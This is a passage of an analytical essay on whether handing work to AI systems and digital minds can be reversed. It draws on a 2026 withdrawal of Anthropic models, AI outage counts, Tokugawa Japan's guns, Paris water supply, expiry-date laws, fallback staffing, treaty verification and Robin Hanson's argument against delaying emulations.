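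The case is much weaker evidence about reversing a transfer, because no work went back to people. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed available. The two models had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on them. Payment data in *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* (Wright, 2026) show that even in August, Fable 5 accounted for just 11% of what businesses spent with Anthropic, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8. A real test would be to switch off every advanced model for a month, several years after hospitals and tax offices had reorganised around them.

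Accidental outages come a little closer to such a test. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis of problems that US users reported with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. It counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. There were six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Part of the rise may reflect growing use, because a service with more users gets more reports from the same fault, and the count does not measure how well people managed without the service. But the outages now interrupt ordinary business processes, which was true of chatbot outages at few firms in 2023.

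The withdrawal may have affected foreign customers more than Anthropic's American ones. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) interpreted it as a warning not to build one's future on American AI. An industry source told Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that global customers would now find it harder to commit to buying American AI. If so, cutting off access once makes doing it again less effective, because customers move to systems that Washington can't turn off. Those customers then depend less on one government's decisions, but no less on AI.

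### Guns in Japan and water in Paris

Japan is the best-known example of a country that gave up a powerful technology. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. After the Tokugawa family won control of the country in the early seventeenth century, it restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops, and production dwindled. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) tells this story, but other historians have objected that it exaggerates the decline, because domains kept stocks of guns and villagers went on using them against wild boar.

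Even the modest version helps explain when reversal works. The Tokugawa had no rival left inside Japan and limited contact with the outside world, so they lost little by letting their weapons fall behind. The samurai, a ruling class trained to fight with swords, also had reason to welcome the change. The change lasted until American warships arrived in 1853 and Japan had to rearm quickly. For digital minds, the equivalent conditions would be a single authority over the whole world or an agreement that nobody broke.

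Paris is a smaller and more successful example of an institution taking back a job it had delegated. From 1985, two private companies distributed the city's water. When their contracts ran out at the end of 2009, the city declined to renew them and its own company took over. It reported savings of about €35 million in the first year and cut the price of water by 8% in 2011.

The city waited for the contracts to expire, so it did not have to compensate anyone for lost profits. It also regained the skills to run the water supply, because many of the companies' employees moved to the public company. A city that had delegated its water supply to digital minds would find few human employees to hire. It could take over the digital minds, if the contract allowed, but would then depend on them as much as the companies had.

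### Measures, expiry dates and fallbacks

Kulveit and colleagues propose that governments and researchers track human influence so that people notice its decline in time. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed material AI produces. For politics, their measures include the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

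These figures would be worth having, but firms could easily distort some of them. For example, a manager who signs whatever the software recommends would count as a human decision-maker. Recording how often managers reject a recommendation, and whether they turn out to be right, would help. The figures also measure present influence more than the chance of recovering it. To estimate that chance, a government could ask how long each essential service could run without AI, how many people can still do the work, and when they last practised.

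Expiry dates make reversal the default. If a law lets AI systems decide benefit claims for only five years, supporters have to win a new vote to extend it, rather than opponents having to win one to repeal it. Expiry dates help most while people still have a workable alternative, because without one renewal becomes a formality. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one concerning Iran every year since 1979. Lawmakers would probably also keep renewing the authority of AI systems in a tax office that had no clerks left to take over.

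Practised fallbacks are meant to preserve people's ability to work without AI. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in 1998, when satellites had made the skill seem pointless, and brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might interfere with the satellites. Restoring the course was fairly easy because books and instruments were available and the Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject. The tax office example suggests that even fifty practising clerks would save years of rebuilding, but they would not be enough if the system failed suddenly and the office needed thousands of people within days. Services that cannot stop, such as hospitals and power grids, would need larger reserves and regular drills in which staff work without AI. Employers would have to pay for skills they hope never to use, so competition would tend to eliminate the reserves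 unless the law required them.

Some of these preparations have to start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that faster technology does not speed up human thought or official timetables. If technology advanced ten times as fast, they write, it would be as if people lived through today's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect that some agreements, such as one to share power after AGI arrives, will be feasible only if people work on them beforehand. If a legislature takes three years to pass a law, the tax office could lose its last clerks before the law passes.

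### International agreement

An agreement among countries would address the fear of falling behind. The most encouraging example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, whose members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave poorer members money to comply. The main reason for caution about the comparison is that manufacturers could switch to substitutes at modest cost, whereas the substitute for a digital worker is a person, who may cost many times as much.

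Inspectors would have to detect cheating on any agreement to limit the number of digital minds. A thousand AI systems that each need half of an H100 chip would draw about 350 kilowatts, which is easy to hide in an ordinary office building. A million would draw 350 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. An agreement could therefore limit large populations much more reliably than small ones, at least until chips become far more efficient.

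MacAskill suggests that AI could enforce such treaties itself, if both countries could verify that their military and police systems would obey the terms. To verify this, researchers would need to read an AI system's goals from its inner workings, which they cannot yet do well enough. The countries would also have to decide how long the treaty should last. A permanent treaty could protect people if a country were tempted to cheat, but any mistakes in it would also be hard to correct.

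Safeguards can also work against one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip factories spread across democratic countries, so that no single government or company controls them all. That would reduce the danger of a dictator with an obedient workforce, but many governments would then have to agree before anyone could switch the whole system off.

### Hanson's case against delay

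Hanson argued in 1994 that delaying emulations would make matters worse, although waiting until safeguards are ready may seem safest if the transfer is so hard to reverse. In his view, if one country banned emulations, somebody would develop them in another, and people might copy themselves in secret even under a world government. Meanwhile, computers would keep getting cheaper, so the change would be more abrupt when it came.

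If the price of computing halves every two years, a company that could have afforded 10,000 emulations on the first day could afford 320,000 after a ten-year delay. Workers would have much less time to adjust, and Hanson thought a sudden change would carry a greater risk of war and other upheaval. It would also be more unequal, because on cheap hardware the first people scanned could run very fast and gain years of experience before anyone else was scanned. Copies of a few dozen of them might then fill almost every job. Hanson hoped researchers would hurry, and he advised politicians to tax emulations and compensate the people who lost out.

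Hanson's argument that delay would make the change more sudden depends on hardware improving while software is delayed. He noted this in a footnote about nanotechnology, where he expected delay to make the change less sudden because ordinary manufacturing would have more time to catch up. A ban on training new AI models would make the change more sudden if chip factories kept expanding, because companies could run far more copies once the ban ended. Limiting the supply of chips would avoid much of this effect. Hanson also left out Korinek and Suh's finding that slower automation protects wages.

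Hanson's argument also leaves out reversibility. A delay that ends too abruptly does harm, but a government can lift it at any time, as the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. Nobody could undo the creation of a billion persons in the same way. A short delay is therefore worth a somewhat more sudden change afterward if people use the time to train staff, set expiry dates and negotiate with rivals. If they do none of these things, Hanson is probably right that they would have been better off starting sooner, with slower and more expensive machines.
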